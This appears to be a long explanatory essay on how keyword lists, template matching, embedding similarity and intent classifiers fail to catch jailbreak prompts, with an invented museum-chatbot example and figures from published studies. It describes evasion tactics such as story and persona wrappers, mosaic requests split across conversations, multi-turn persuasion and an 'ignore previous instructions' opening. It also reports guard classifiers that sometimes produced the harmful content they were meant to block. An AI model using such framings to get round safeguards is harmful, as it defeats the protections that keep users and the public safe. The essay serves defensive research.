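Jailbreak prompts sometimes use grief and desperation, but a filter that flagged these would also flag people in real distress, who write the same sentences. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a study of the instructions given to people who test models, reproduces test prompts that contain first-person expressions of despair. One attributes them to a client in a crisis centre. Without the surrounding scene, those words would look the same as a message from someone who needed help that night. An intent classifier trained on such prompts as examples of attacks could learn to treat the despair itself as a sign of an attack.

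Blocking every message that mentions despair would probably do more harm than good. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a chatbot they are in despair, and ten of them say so only to get a harmful request past the filter. Blocking all the messages stops those ten but also turns away 990 people who meant what they wrote. Nobody knows the real proportion, but distress is common, and most people who mention it have no reason to invent it. A false refusal is also more harmful here than in a conversation about stage magic, because the person may have finally asked for help.

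A sincere request can still be unsafe to answer. A person in despair may ask for information they could use to hurt themselves, and a model that gives it out of apparent kindness has failed them. The distress experiment suggests a milder version of the same problem, in which models endorse a bad decision more readily when the user is upset. Honest users, who aren't attempting a jailbreak, are the most exposed to this weakness.

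A safeguard therefore shouldn't try to decide whether the distress is real. The chatbot can respond kindly either way, and judge the request by what someone could do with the information. At the museum, it can tell the grieving daughter that it is sorry and talk about her father for as long as she likes, without knowing whether he existed and without describing the hinges.

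## Why keyword and pattern filters miss these prompts

A filter can check each message against a stored word list, stored jailbreak prompts, or numbers that represent those prompts, without assessing the user's motives. These comparisons are fast and take little computation, and with a word list the developer can see exactly why the filter blocked a message. But they depend on a message's wording or its resemblance to other texts, and a new framing can change both while the user's goal stays the same.

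### Word lists

A word-list filter searches each message for the listed words and phrases. If it finds one, it blocks the message or removes the match. Otherwise the message goes on to the chatbot. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering*, the documentation for one commercial filter, gives typical settings. By default, that filter ignores capitalization, matches whole words only and replaces each match with a label.

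Whole-word matching stops "trick" from catching "tricky", but it also lets "tricks" through unless the list contains the plural. Azure OpenAI customers can enter either an exact phrase or a regular expression, a pattern that can match many strings (Microsoft, *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*). One regular expression can cover both the singular and the plural.

Suppose the museum's list of blocked phrases includes "vanishing cabinet", "secret panel" and "how the trick works". A theatre critic asks the chatbot what year the vanishing cabinet first appeared on stage. The program blocks the question because it contains a listed phrase, even though the answer is on the poster in the lobby.

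Another visitor asks for a scene in which an old performer shows his apprentice the tall box on stage and where his assistant goes once the doors close. The request contains none of the listed phrases, so the program lets it through. If the chatbot writes the scene accurately, it reveals the secret.

The museum could add "box", "stage" and "assistant" to the list, but then the chatbot couldn't tell anyone when the box office opens. A longer list blocks more of the requests the museum wants to stop, but also more harmless ones.

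*Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured this trade-off on a different task, screening documents before a model trains on them. On two test sets, a list of 6,178 terms related to biological risk caught 98% of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but only 58% and 44% of the documents it flagged were among them. The writers of those documents had no reason to hide their subject, but people who write jailbreak prompts often do, so a word list would probably catch a smaller share of their requests.

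A developer can also apply the list to the chatbot's replies. This gives the museum a second chance to catch the secret, because a scene that reveals it will probably mention a panel or a hinge. But the list would have to include those words, and then the chatbot could not discuss the hinges on the museum's antique doors. Replacing listed words with a label is no better, because a reply can still explain how to work the cabinet after its name is removed.

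### Matching known templates

A template match looks for longer stretches of text. Many circulated prompts have a fixed wrapper with a gap for the user's question, so the developer stores only the wrapper. The program then checks whether each message contains the stored text or a distinctive phrase from it. A looser version uses edit distance, which counts the edits separating the two texts, and accepts a match if the count is low enough. In both versions, the question in the gap has no effect on the decision.

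This can catch a lot of copying. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) gathered 76 reusable prompts from archived copies of the website JailbreakChat. They note that in practice people replace a prompt's placeholder with their question and leave the rest alone.

The same study gives a rough idea of how many jailbreak prompts a search for a few distinctive phrases can find. Piet and colleagues wanted to pick out the reusable jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection. They first set aside 1,036 prompts that were mostly long stories written for a single purpose. Then they searched the rest for phrases common in well-known wrappers, such as a request to confirm that the model has understood.

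The phrase search matched 318 prompts, and the researchers confirmed 223 of them as reusable jailbreaks. When they read the remaining 1,320 prompts by hand, they found another 715. About 70% of the matches were correct, but the search found only about 24% of the reusable jailbreaks.

They wrote these patterns to save themselves work, and a developer who kept adding phrases would find more. But the 70% comes from a collection in which jailbreak prompts were common. In ordinary conversations, where such prompts are much rarer, a larger share of the matches would be harmless. For example, a match could come from a teacher asking a chatbot to confirm that it has understood.

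Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write the patterns. The model turned known attacks into regular expressions, then revised these to match both the attacks and generated variants while matching as few harmless prompts as possible. Given one example of each of six attack strategies, the model produced expressions that cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 15.

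The regular expressions did much worse on held-out versions of the strategies. Several of the six strategies use a program to write the attack, so the 15-fold figure may not apply to prompts that people share. The drop on held-out versions probably applies more widely, because a regular expression matches particular strings, and a new version of an attack can use different ones.

### Similarity matching

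Developers use similarity matching to catch rewordings that an exact comparison would miss. A model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, even if they have few words in common.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter of this kind. The researchers started with 15,237 unsafe English prompts and removed duplicates, very short texts and malformed ones. They kept a prompt only if at least one of two existing filters also classed it as unsafe, which left 13,811. An embedding model turned each prompt into a vector of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1.

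When a new message x arrives, the model converts it in the same way. The program then compares it with every stored prompt c and keeps the highest score:

s(x) = max f(x) · c, taken over all stored prompts c

Here f(x) is the embedding of the message, and the dot is the dot product. Because every embedding has length 1, the score is 1 for two identical embeddings and lower for less similar ones. The program blocks the message if s(x) reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose using examples kept out of the final test.

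In an invented example, each text's embedding has two numbers. The museum has stored one jailbreak prompt, a bedtime story about a retired magician, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and it uses a threshold of 0.9.

| New message | Embedding | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt with a few words changed | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | Blocked |
| A parent's request for a harmless story about a magician | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | Blocked |
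| A supposed carpenter's request for the cabinet's plans | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | Passed |
| A question about opening hours | (1, 0) | 0.60 | Passed |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 would let the parent's request through and still block the lightly edited copy, but it would also let through looser rewordings of the jailbreak prompt. Lowering it to 0.8 would catch the carpenter prompt but block more harmless stories. No threshold can block the carpenter prompt and allow the parent's request, because the parent's request is closer to the stored prompt than the carpenter prompt is.

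Comparing the whole text adds to the problem because the question is a small part of most jailbreak prompts, so the embedding is likely to reflect the wrapper more than the question. The filter's result then depends mostly on how familiar the wrapper is rather than on the user's goal.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of similarity matching, which it says detects paraphrased and restructured attacks and misses few variations of known techniques. That is plausible for a lightly reworded prompt, since its meaning hardly changes. Similarity matching doesn't help with the carpenter's request, which isn't a variation of the stored story.

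*JBShield* (2025) tested a simpler method that measured how close each new prompt's embedding was to the average embeddings of harmless and harmful prompts. Across five models and nine kinds of attack, the method's mean F1 score was 0.62. F1 combines the share of attacks a method catches with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and a perfect score is 1. In a test where half the prompts were attacks, a filter that blocked everything would score 0.67.

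The study's own method, which looks for concepts in the model's internal activity, scored 0.94. An average blurs many different prompts, so searching for the nearest stored prompt might score above 0.62. Still, the result is evidence against relying on overall resemblance alone.

### The map of prompt meanings

Shen and colleagues examined how closely jailbreak prompts resemble ordinary ones. They used an embedding model to turn each prompt in their collection into a list of 384 numbers, then compressed each list to two so they could plot the prompts on a map. Another program labelled the regions of the map with words that summarised the prompts there.

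Most of the jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary prompts in a region labelled "game-player-user-story". The researchers read these ordinary prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character. Circulated jailbreak prompts often do the same, so the overlap makes sense. Shen and colleagues concluded that this overlap would make jailbreak prompts hard to detect by meaning.

The map probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is for a general chatbot. Piet and colleagues point out that the ordinary prompts came from forums mostly devoted to role-playing and world-building, and in their own dataset they replaced these prompts with real conversations. A chatbot that mostly answers questions about spreadsheets would receive far fewer innocent stories that could be confused with jailbreak prompts than one made for writing fiction.

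Reducing 384 numbers to two also discards information. Two groups can overlap on a map and still be separable in the full data, just as two aeroplanes at different heights can appear at the same spot on a radar screen.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* provides evidence that jailbreak prompts can be separated from ordinary ones. The researchers trained a model on word frequencies, using data mostly from Shen and colleagues and giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection. It achieved an AUC of 0.986, meaning it scored a randomly chosen jailbreak prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 98.6% of the time. It missed 4.2% of the jailbreak prompts.

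The same study trained models on embeddings from BERT, an older language model, without adjusting BERT for the task. These models missed 19% to 27% of the jailbreak prompts, while models that used word frequencies missed 4% to 15%. In this test, the particular words in a prompt were a better guide than a general summary of its meaning. That fits the map, because a summary that groups all role-play together can lose the details that distinguish a jailbreak from a game.

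The low miss rates may not hold for new prompts. The researchers split the data at random, and circulated prompts include many near-copies, so a model could often have trained on one version of a prompt and been tested on another. A model that learns word frequencies also differs from a fixed list because it weighs many words together, so no single word has to decide the result.

### Three versions of GPT-3.5

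Shen and colleagues sent the same forbidden questions to three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, first alone and then inside jailbreak prompts. The table shows the attack success rates separately for prompts from the 11 large communities and from the small ones.

| Version | No jailbreak prompt | Large communities, average | Large communities, best prompt | Small communities, average | Small communities, best prompt |
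|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The jailbreak prompts' success rate hardly changed between March and June, then fell sharply in November. The model still answered the forbidden questions as often as before when they were asked directly, so it had not become more cautious about their subjects. In November, putting a forbidden question inside a widely shared jailbreak prompt made an answer much less likely than asking the question directly.

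The researchers then put harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, into prompts that no longer worked. The November version refused to answer, which suggests that it was recognising the wrapper.

Shen and colleagues reasonably inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard, but they could observe only the replies. Either a separate filter that matched templates or further refusal training on known jailbreak prompts could produce this pattern. Such training apparently had the same effect on Claude v1.3.

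Small changes to the wording of the old prompts recovered much of their success.

Prompts from small communities also held up slightly better in November, although they had been slightly weaker in March. Three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Template recognition would produce this pattern if OpenAI had collected the popular prompts and missed some of the rare ones. But the averages differ by only six percentage points, which is weak evidence by itself.

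A safeguard that recognises old wrappers can block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Suppose the museum blocks a bedtime-story prompt that visitors have been sharing. A parent who copies it to ask for a story about a lost rabbit gets a refusal, while a visitor who invents a new setting for the cabinet gets the secret. If someone notices the new setting and adds it to the store, the safeguard stops the next copy, but it also blocks harmless requests that use the same text.

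The harm from false refusals depends on the wrapper. Few people need a notorious jailbreak prompt to add 1 and 1, so blocking its exact text does honest users little harm. The harm grows as the match becomes looser, because a filter that blocks anything resembling a role-play jailbreak will also block ordinary games and stories.

### What these filters are still good for

Exact template matching removes exact copies of known jailbreak prompts with little compute, because it doesn't run a language model. An ordinary message is very unlikely to contain several hundred words of a known wrapper by chance, so false positives are rare. Developers can add a newly discovered prompt to the store without retraining anything, but they have to update the store constantly. Even a trained detector can become less accurate over time. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of data and left it unchanged,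 and over nine months the share of jailbreak prompts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Companies still offer word lists, often for a narrower purpose than stopping jailbreaks. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, that looks for exact matches in prompts and replies, and suggests using it for profanity, offensive language and the names of competitors or products. A word list suits these jobs fairly well because the company wants to keep out the word itself. According to AWS's *GuardrailManagedWords*, the service's only ready-made list is for profanity.

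Microsoft also treats word lists as a supplement to other safeguards. Its *content filtering* describes the standard system for Azure OpenAI as trained classifiers that check prompts and replies. When Sadiq (2025) asked on a Microsoft forum whether Azure had a built-in list for blocking "obvious bad words", a moderator replied that it had a default content filter but no default list. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lets customers combine their own Azure word lists with trained severity scores and a jailbreak detector in one policy.

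*EGS* (2026), a paper on safeguards for educational chatbots, shows how much judgement a useful keyword list still requires. It scored words by risk and tested keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and the top 5% gave the best F1 score. Experts then removed terms that caused too many false alarms and added dangerous ones that the scoring had missed, partly in response to problems in actual use. The final list had 350 entries.

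Some terms with high risk scores, such as "hate speech," also appeared in legitimate questions. One example in the paper is a student's question, "What is the difference between free speech and hate speech?" The researchers removed or down-weighted terms that were likely to block such questions.

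## Why filters that judge intent miss them

An intent classifier learns from labelled examples instead of comparing each message with a list, so it can flag jailbreak prompts with new wording that a keyword filter might miss. But its only input is the text, which doesn't always show what the writer wants.

### From a text to a decision

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier of this kind, made by training a general language model on a public collection of prompts and replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe. For each example, the classifier gives every label a probability. The training program calculates a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and adjusts the classifier to reduce it. If the correct label is "unsafe", the penalty is 1.17 when the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.31, and 0.11 when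 it gives 0.9.

After training, each new message gets a raw score for each label, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the request for a bedtime story about the museum's cabinet scores 1.2 for "safe" and 0.4 for "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is:

e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^1.2) = 1.49 / 4.81 = 0.31

The label with the higher probability wins, so the request goes through to the chatbot.

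GLiGuard also scores each prompt for 14 kinds of harm. If any score reaches 0.5, it classifies the prompt as unsafe, whatever the main verdict was. This rule raised the F1 score (out of 100) from 95.8 to 99.0 on the HarmBench requests. On a test set from OpenAI, it lowered the score from 73.0 to 69.0 because the classifier flagged more harmless prompts. Also counting 11 labels for jailbreak strategies, one of which covers emotional appeals, lowered the OpenAI score further, to 66.9, and the default rule leaves those labels out.

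GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters. The six rival classifiers in the study are language models with 7 to 27 billion parameters that write their verdicts as text. GLiGuard judged a short text in 26 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter rival took 426 milliseconds. Speed matters because a filter has to run on every message.

### The same text from two people

Suppose a novelist and a rival magician send the museum's chatbot identical messages asking for a scene in which a retired magician repairs the cabinet. The classifier must give both messages the same score, because the score depends only on the text.

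If 100 people send this message and four of them want the secret, the most accurate score for it is 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, all 100 messages go through. Lowering the threshold enough to block the four would also block the 96 from honest writers. A better classifier would make the same mistakes, because both groups send the same message.

The people who label training and test examples can't see who wrote them either, so they have to guess intent from the same evidence. Zaratiana and colleagues read some of GLiGuard's errors and thought many of the labels were questionable. For example, a request for ways to avoid getting involved in illegal gambling was labelled unsafe, while a request for help finding a hit man was labelled safe. They were reviewing their own classifier and gave no counts, so it's unclear how many of its apparent errors were really labelling errors.

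### A formula for goal and framing

Farzam and colleagues express the effect of framing as a formula for the chatbot's own choice between complying and refusing:

Π = ω(F)ᵀ(r − b), and the model complies if Π > U

Here r lists the rewards of carrying out the task and b lists the penalties, with one number for each consideration. The framing F determines the weights ω(F), which set how much each consideration counts. The formula takes the dot product of these weights and the differences r − b. U is a threshold the model has learned.

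Suppose the museum's chatbot has two considerations. Pleasing the visitor brings a reward of 4 and no penalty, and giving away the secret brings a penalty of 5 and no reward. The difference r − b is then (4, −5). With a threshold of 1, three framings of the same goal give these results:

| Framing | Weights | Π | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4 | Refuse |
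| Supposed carpenter | (0.6, 0.4) | 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 | Refuse |
| Bedtime story | (0.8, 0.2) | 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2 | Comply |

The goal is the same in every row, so r − b never changes. The bedtime story succeeds because it gives more weight to pleasing the visitor and less to keeping the secret.

Farzam and colleagues took this model from psychological theories in which an attitude is a weighted sum of considerations. The formula itself doesn't show that a chatbot calculates anything like Π, and the numbers in the table are invented.

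The formula also describes the chatbot, not a separate filter, but it helps show what a filter would need to do. A filter that could estimate r − b, the part that depends on the goal, would give the same verdict in all three rows. But a classifier that reads the whole prompt gets the goal and the framing mixed together.

It may not always be possible to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. A bedtime story usually needs fewer measurements than a repair manual, so changing the framing can also change how much the user is asking for. Farzam and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that some goals and framings can't be combined in a coherent prompt.

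### Long stories

Several of the unsafe prompts that GLiGuard missed placed the request inside an elaborate story or gave the model a persona. Zaratiana and colleagues suggest that long, sophisticated narratives "dilute the harm signal". This explanation is plausible, but they based it on reading a subset of the errors and haven't tested it.

A simplified average shows how dilution could work. Suppose a filter scores every token for harm and takes the mean. A prompt has 555 tokens, the average length of the circulated jailbreak prompts from 2023. The request takes up 20 of them, which score 0.9 each, and the other 535 belong to the story and score 0.05 each:

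(20 × 0.9 + 535 × 0.05) / 555 = 44.75 / 555 = 0.08

The request alone would score 0.9, above a threshold of 0.5. The story lowers the score to 0.08 without changing a word of the request.

GLiGuard doesn't average token scores this way. It processes the labels and the whole text together, so a short request could in principle still determine the result. The calculation only illustrates why adding harmless text might help a harmful request get through.

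A filter that used the highest token score instead of the average would catch the request at 0.9, but it would also flag any harmless message containing one alarming word. GLiGuard already makes some mistakes of this kind. It flagged a person who wrote about burning something down to avoid a financial setback, and it labelled the fragment "Her email inbox" a privacy violation.

The classifier also flagged a prompt that told the model to ignore its previous instructions and act as an experienced marketer. Jailbreak prompts often open this way, but the test set's labellers considered this request harmless. The classifier was apparently reacting to the familiar opening, much as a template filter would.

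Some of the missed prompts were only one sentence long, so length can't explain all the misses. These prompts implied harm without naming it, or asked for misleading health claims as if this were an ordinary writing job.

### Messages judged alone

GLiGuard classifies each prompt separately, so it can miss a request whose meaning depends on an earlier message. A visitor might ask a museum's chatbot for a story about a magician and his assistant, then have the assistant step into a trick cabinet, then ask "What does she touch next?" That question isn't suspicious on its own, but the answer could reveal the cabinet's hidden panel.

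The same limitation causes false alarms. GLiGuard tended to flag short fragments from longer conversations, such as "Like a gun?", because they provided too little context.

Such a filter is therefore poor at detecting pressure that builds over several messages. In the Wharton experiments, the most effective persuasion technique was to get the model to answer an easier, related request first. A filter that read only the final message would miss the earlier exchange that made the model more likely to answer the forbidden request. If the final message were as vague as the visitor's, the filter might miss the request too.

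Giving the filter the whole conversation would help with these cases, but not if the user spread the request over several conversations. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mosaic prompt. The user asks for parts that are harmless by themselves and puts the answers together afterwards. At the museum, one conversation might be about concealed hinges in antique furniture and another about how stage lighting hides a gap.

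Asking for information in parts takes more knowledge than copying a DAN prompt, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who knows that much may hardly need the chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

### Framings missing from the training data

A classifier learns from the attacks in its training data, and a new framing may have little in common with them. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested how well detectors carry over from one type of attack to another. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and recorded which attempts succeeded on five open models. Then they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict success from each model's hidden states.

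When the same attack types appeared in training and testing, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and over 80% on three. Guessing would have given 50%. When the ten most successful attack types were left out of the training data one at a time, average accuracy on the missing type ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe.

The highest averages all came from Ministral 8B, which its developers had not trained for safety. On the other four models, no average was above 64%, and many results for single attack types were worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, but added that their probes might have missed a common feature.

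These results apply only indirectly to intent classifiers. The probes used the chatbot's hidden states to predict whether an attack would work on that chatbot, while an intent classifier uses the text to classify the request as harmful or harmless. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on whether the jailbreak works, so judging intent may generalise to new kinds of attack better than predicting success does. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a detector trained on role-play will recognise an unfamiliar kind of attack.

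Most jailbreak prompts resemble earlier ones. The detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months still caught the great majority of jailbreak prompts at the end. A trained classifier catches near-copies of old prompts more easily than prompts with a framing its developers never considered. Poetry may be one such framing, since researchers have found that chatbots sometimes answer requests written as verse that they refuse in prose.

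### Classifiers that answer the question

Developers often make a classifier by further training a general chat model to write verdicts, and some of the chat model's old behaviour can survive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public classifiers and found two that sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful material that the classifier was supposed to block.

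Young identified these responses with a program that looked for long, conversational text, and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate. Young hypothesizes that some prompts trigger the original assistant behaviour when the safety training hasn't replaced it thoroughly enough, but the study didn't test this.

The damage this does depends on the rest of the system. A program normally reads the filter's output to find a verdict, so the user wouldn't see the harmful text unless the system displayed it. More likely, the program would find no verdict and have to pass or block the message by default. GLiGuard can't fail this way because it produces only scores for a fixed set of labels.

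The accuracy of classifiers that write their verdicts can also depend on how the developer words their instructions. Young tested five of them on the same 1,445 prompts with seven different sets of instructions. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one percentage point.

### Three filters in 2023

The study that collected the 1,405 circulated prompts also tested three external filters on GPT-3.5. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the filters of the time added little to the model's own refusals. Without a filter, the jailbreak prompts had an average attack success rate of 0.685.

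| Filter | What it checked | Cut in average success | Cut for the most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | The reply | 0.091 | 0.431 |
| OpenChatKit's moderation model | The question and the reply | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| NeMo-Guardrails | The question | 0.019 | 0.024 |

Even with the best of the three filters, the average prompt succeeded 59% of the time. The researchers suspected that the filters' training data was too limited. Their example was a reply that suggested ways to create hate speech but contained no explicit hate speech.

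OpenAI's filter did much better against the most effective prompt, which had succeeded 99.4% of the time without it. This may have had little to do with recognising intent. The filter screened for categories such as violence, sexual content, hate and harassment, yet two of its biggest reductions in jailbreak success were for questions about health and the law. It may have been reacting to offensive language in the replies, since some jailbreak prompts require the persona to swear. If so, the same advice from a politer persona might have passed the filter.

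The average results also look worse because the forbidden questions covered financial advice and political lobbying, which a filter for violence and hate is not designed to block.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Young's comparison is the clearest test of how newer classifiers handle prompts they are unlikely to have seen. It tested them on 1,300 prompts from public collections, including jailbreaks that circulated in 2022 and 2023, and on 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business or research. The table leaves out a community-made version of LlamaGuard, for which the study has no separate results on new prompts.

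| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
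| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Every classifier did worse on the new prompts, and the one with the best overall score dropped the most. Young suggests that some classifiers may have learned the public test sets, perhaps because the prompts were in their training data, but says the study can't prove this.

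Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the 145 new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B hardly ever blocks anything, so it gets most of the harmless prompts right, which raises its score on the public set. When only harmful prompts count, its drop shrinks from 26 percentage points to about three, according to a rough calculation from the published totals. Qwen3Guard's drop stays near 60 points, so the mix can't explain it.

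The new prompts may also have been harder to judge fairly. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. An honest supplier could send the same message. Young counts it as an attack, and the people who labelled the new prompts agreed with each other almost perfectly, but that agreement doesn't help a filter identify the sender. Some of the "missed" attacks are therefore probably messages that a filter could reasonably pass.

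Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop from public prompts to new ones, but it did poorly on both. It caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, which implies that it gave no clear verdict on the remaining 38% or so. These results make it doubtful that the classifier is one of the better choices against new attacks, as Young considers it.

The classifiers in the test also still failed on old framings. At least seven of the ten failed on each of 291 prompts, mostly role-play jailbreaks such as DAN and requests presented as research. But some circulated prompts have only a placeholder where the question should go. If Young's set included prompts like that, they would have contained no harmful goal for a filter to detect.

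The *GLiGuard* comparison from May 2026 gives more recent numbers but doesn't separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. Across five sets of prompts, the average F1 scores of the seven classifiers ranged from 69.6 for ShieldGemma-27B to 89.4 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. GLiGuard scored 87.7 and Qwen3Guard 88.7.

The scores behind those averages vary widely between test sets. Qwen3Guard scored 100 on HarmBench and 68.8 on OpenAI's set, while ShieldGemma scored 57.3 and 80.5. A developer who chose a filter by its score on one test set could easily pick the wrong one for another kind of traffic. A filter can also score well on published prompts and poorly on new ones, as Qwen3Guard did in Young's test.

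Neither comparison measures pressure over several messages. Young tested single messages only, and GLiGuard doesn't have access to the earlier conversation.

### Claims that no filter can be complete

Some researchers argue that filters outside the model will always miss something, however well developers train them. Glukhov and colleagues made this argument for output filters in 2023. They assume that a model can follow any instruction to disguise its reply in a reversible way, and that the filter has no information about which disguises the user can undo. Any innocent-looking reply could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter would have to block every reply to be sure of blocking the forbidden ones.

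This result doesn't cover input filters. For those, Glukhov and colleagues rely on an older theorem that no general procedure can work out from a computer program's text how the program will behave. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to messages of limited length. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

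They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem. A company can restrict what untrusted users and inputs can reach, monitor users, or limit the chatbot to pre-approved inputs and outputs. The last option gives the strongest control but removes most of what makes a chatbot useful. At the museum, the chatbot would become a menu of prepared questions. The argument doesn't cover safeguards that read the model's internal states.

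*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model could exist for which no prompt filter works, provided that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles take a long time to solve. The model has time to solve such a puzzle and recover the harmful request hidden in it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt apart from a harmless one.

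The assumption about speed is realistic, because companies want filters that cost much less to run than the chatbot. It also formalizes Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it protects. But the developers of a filter that capable would also need a way to make sure it was safe.

Ball and colleagues have a separate result for output filters, which holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies only when it is very difficult to judge whether a reply is harmful, as it might be with a complex business plan.

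The researchers concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in computer security have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This history is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it isn't evidence that existing chatbots have the weakness in the proof.

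These arguments also do little to explain why filters miss circulated prompts. A story about a retired magician makes its request in plain English, not encrypted text, and no theorem prevents a filter from judging it correctly. The proofs don't estimate how many ordinary jailbreak prompts a filter will miss, and a filter that stopped 99% of them would still be incomplete in the proofs' sense.

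## Safeguards that look past the framing, and what they cost

The usual filters stop familiar jailbreak prompts far more reliably than new ones. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested 17 kinds of attack on nine models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, with no defences, with each of eight defences alone, and with all eight together.

The three circulated prompts in the test, the most upvoted on JailbreakChat, succeeded 43% to 62% of the time without defences. A small classifier called Prompt Guard reduced all three rates to zero by itself. PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the chatbot's replies, were much harder to block. They succeeded 64% and 65% of the time without defences, 56% and 59% against Prompt Guard, and 16% and 19% against all eight defences. DrAttack, which swaps telling words for innocent-looking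 ones, still succeeded 36% of the time. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the new and natural wording these attacks produce, since prompts derived from a few old templates resemble one another.

The exact rates are hard to trust, because the 160 questions appear to be the set that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, and the models answered 42% of them without a jailbreak. Success rates also don't measure how a defence affects harmless messages. The Prompt Guard filter flagged nearly every political request when Yadav and colleagues tested it.

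A safeguard must rely on something other than a prompt's wording to handle new wordings. Researchers have tried training on contrasting examples, checking the model's answer, reading the model's internal state, and using models that reason over a written policy.

### Contrasting training examples

A model trained to refuse harmful requests framed as fiction can come to refuse harmless fiction too. Developers can counter this by also training it on harmless requests with the same framing, so that the framing no longer predicts whether the model should refuse.

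*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public collection of about 262,000 prompts and replies built on this plan. It has four kinds of example, which for the museum's chatbot might look like this:

- A plain harmful request asks how the vanishing cabinet works, and the paired reply is a refusal.
- A plain harmless request uses similar words, such as how to make a stain on a cabinet vanish, and the paired reply answers it.
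- A wrapped harmful request has the retired magician take his apprentice through the cabinet panel by panel, and the paired reply is a refusal.
- A wrapped harmless request has the same magician search for a lost rabbit, and the paired reply is a story.

To make the wrappers realistic, the researchers took 16,854 jailbreak-like prompts from logs of real conversations. They read about 200 and found 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to find more, for a total of 5,688 distinct tactics. Language models rewrote the plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics at a time, and produced the wrapped harmless requests in a similar way.

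The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The last column of the table shows results on XSTest, a published test that includes harmless questions with alarming wording.

| Safety examples added | DAN-type prompts that succeeded | Harmless wrapped prompts refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
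| Plain requests only | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
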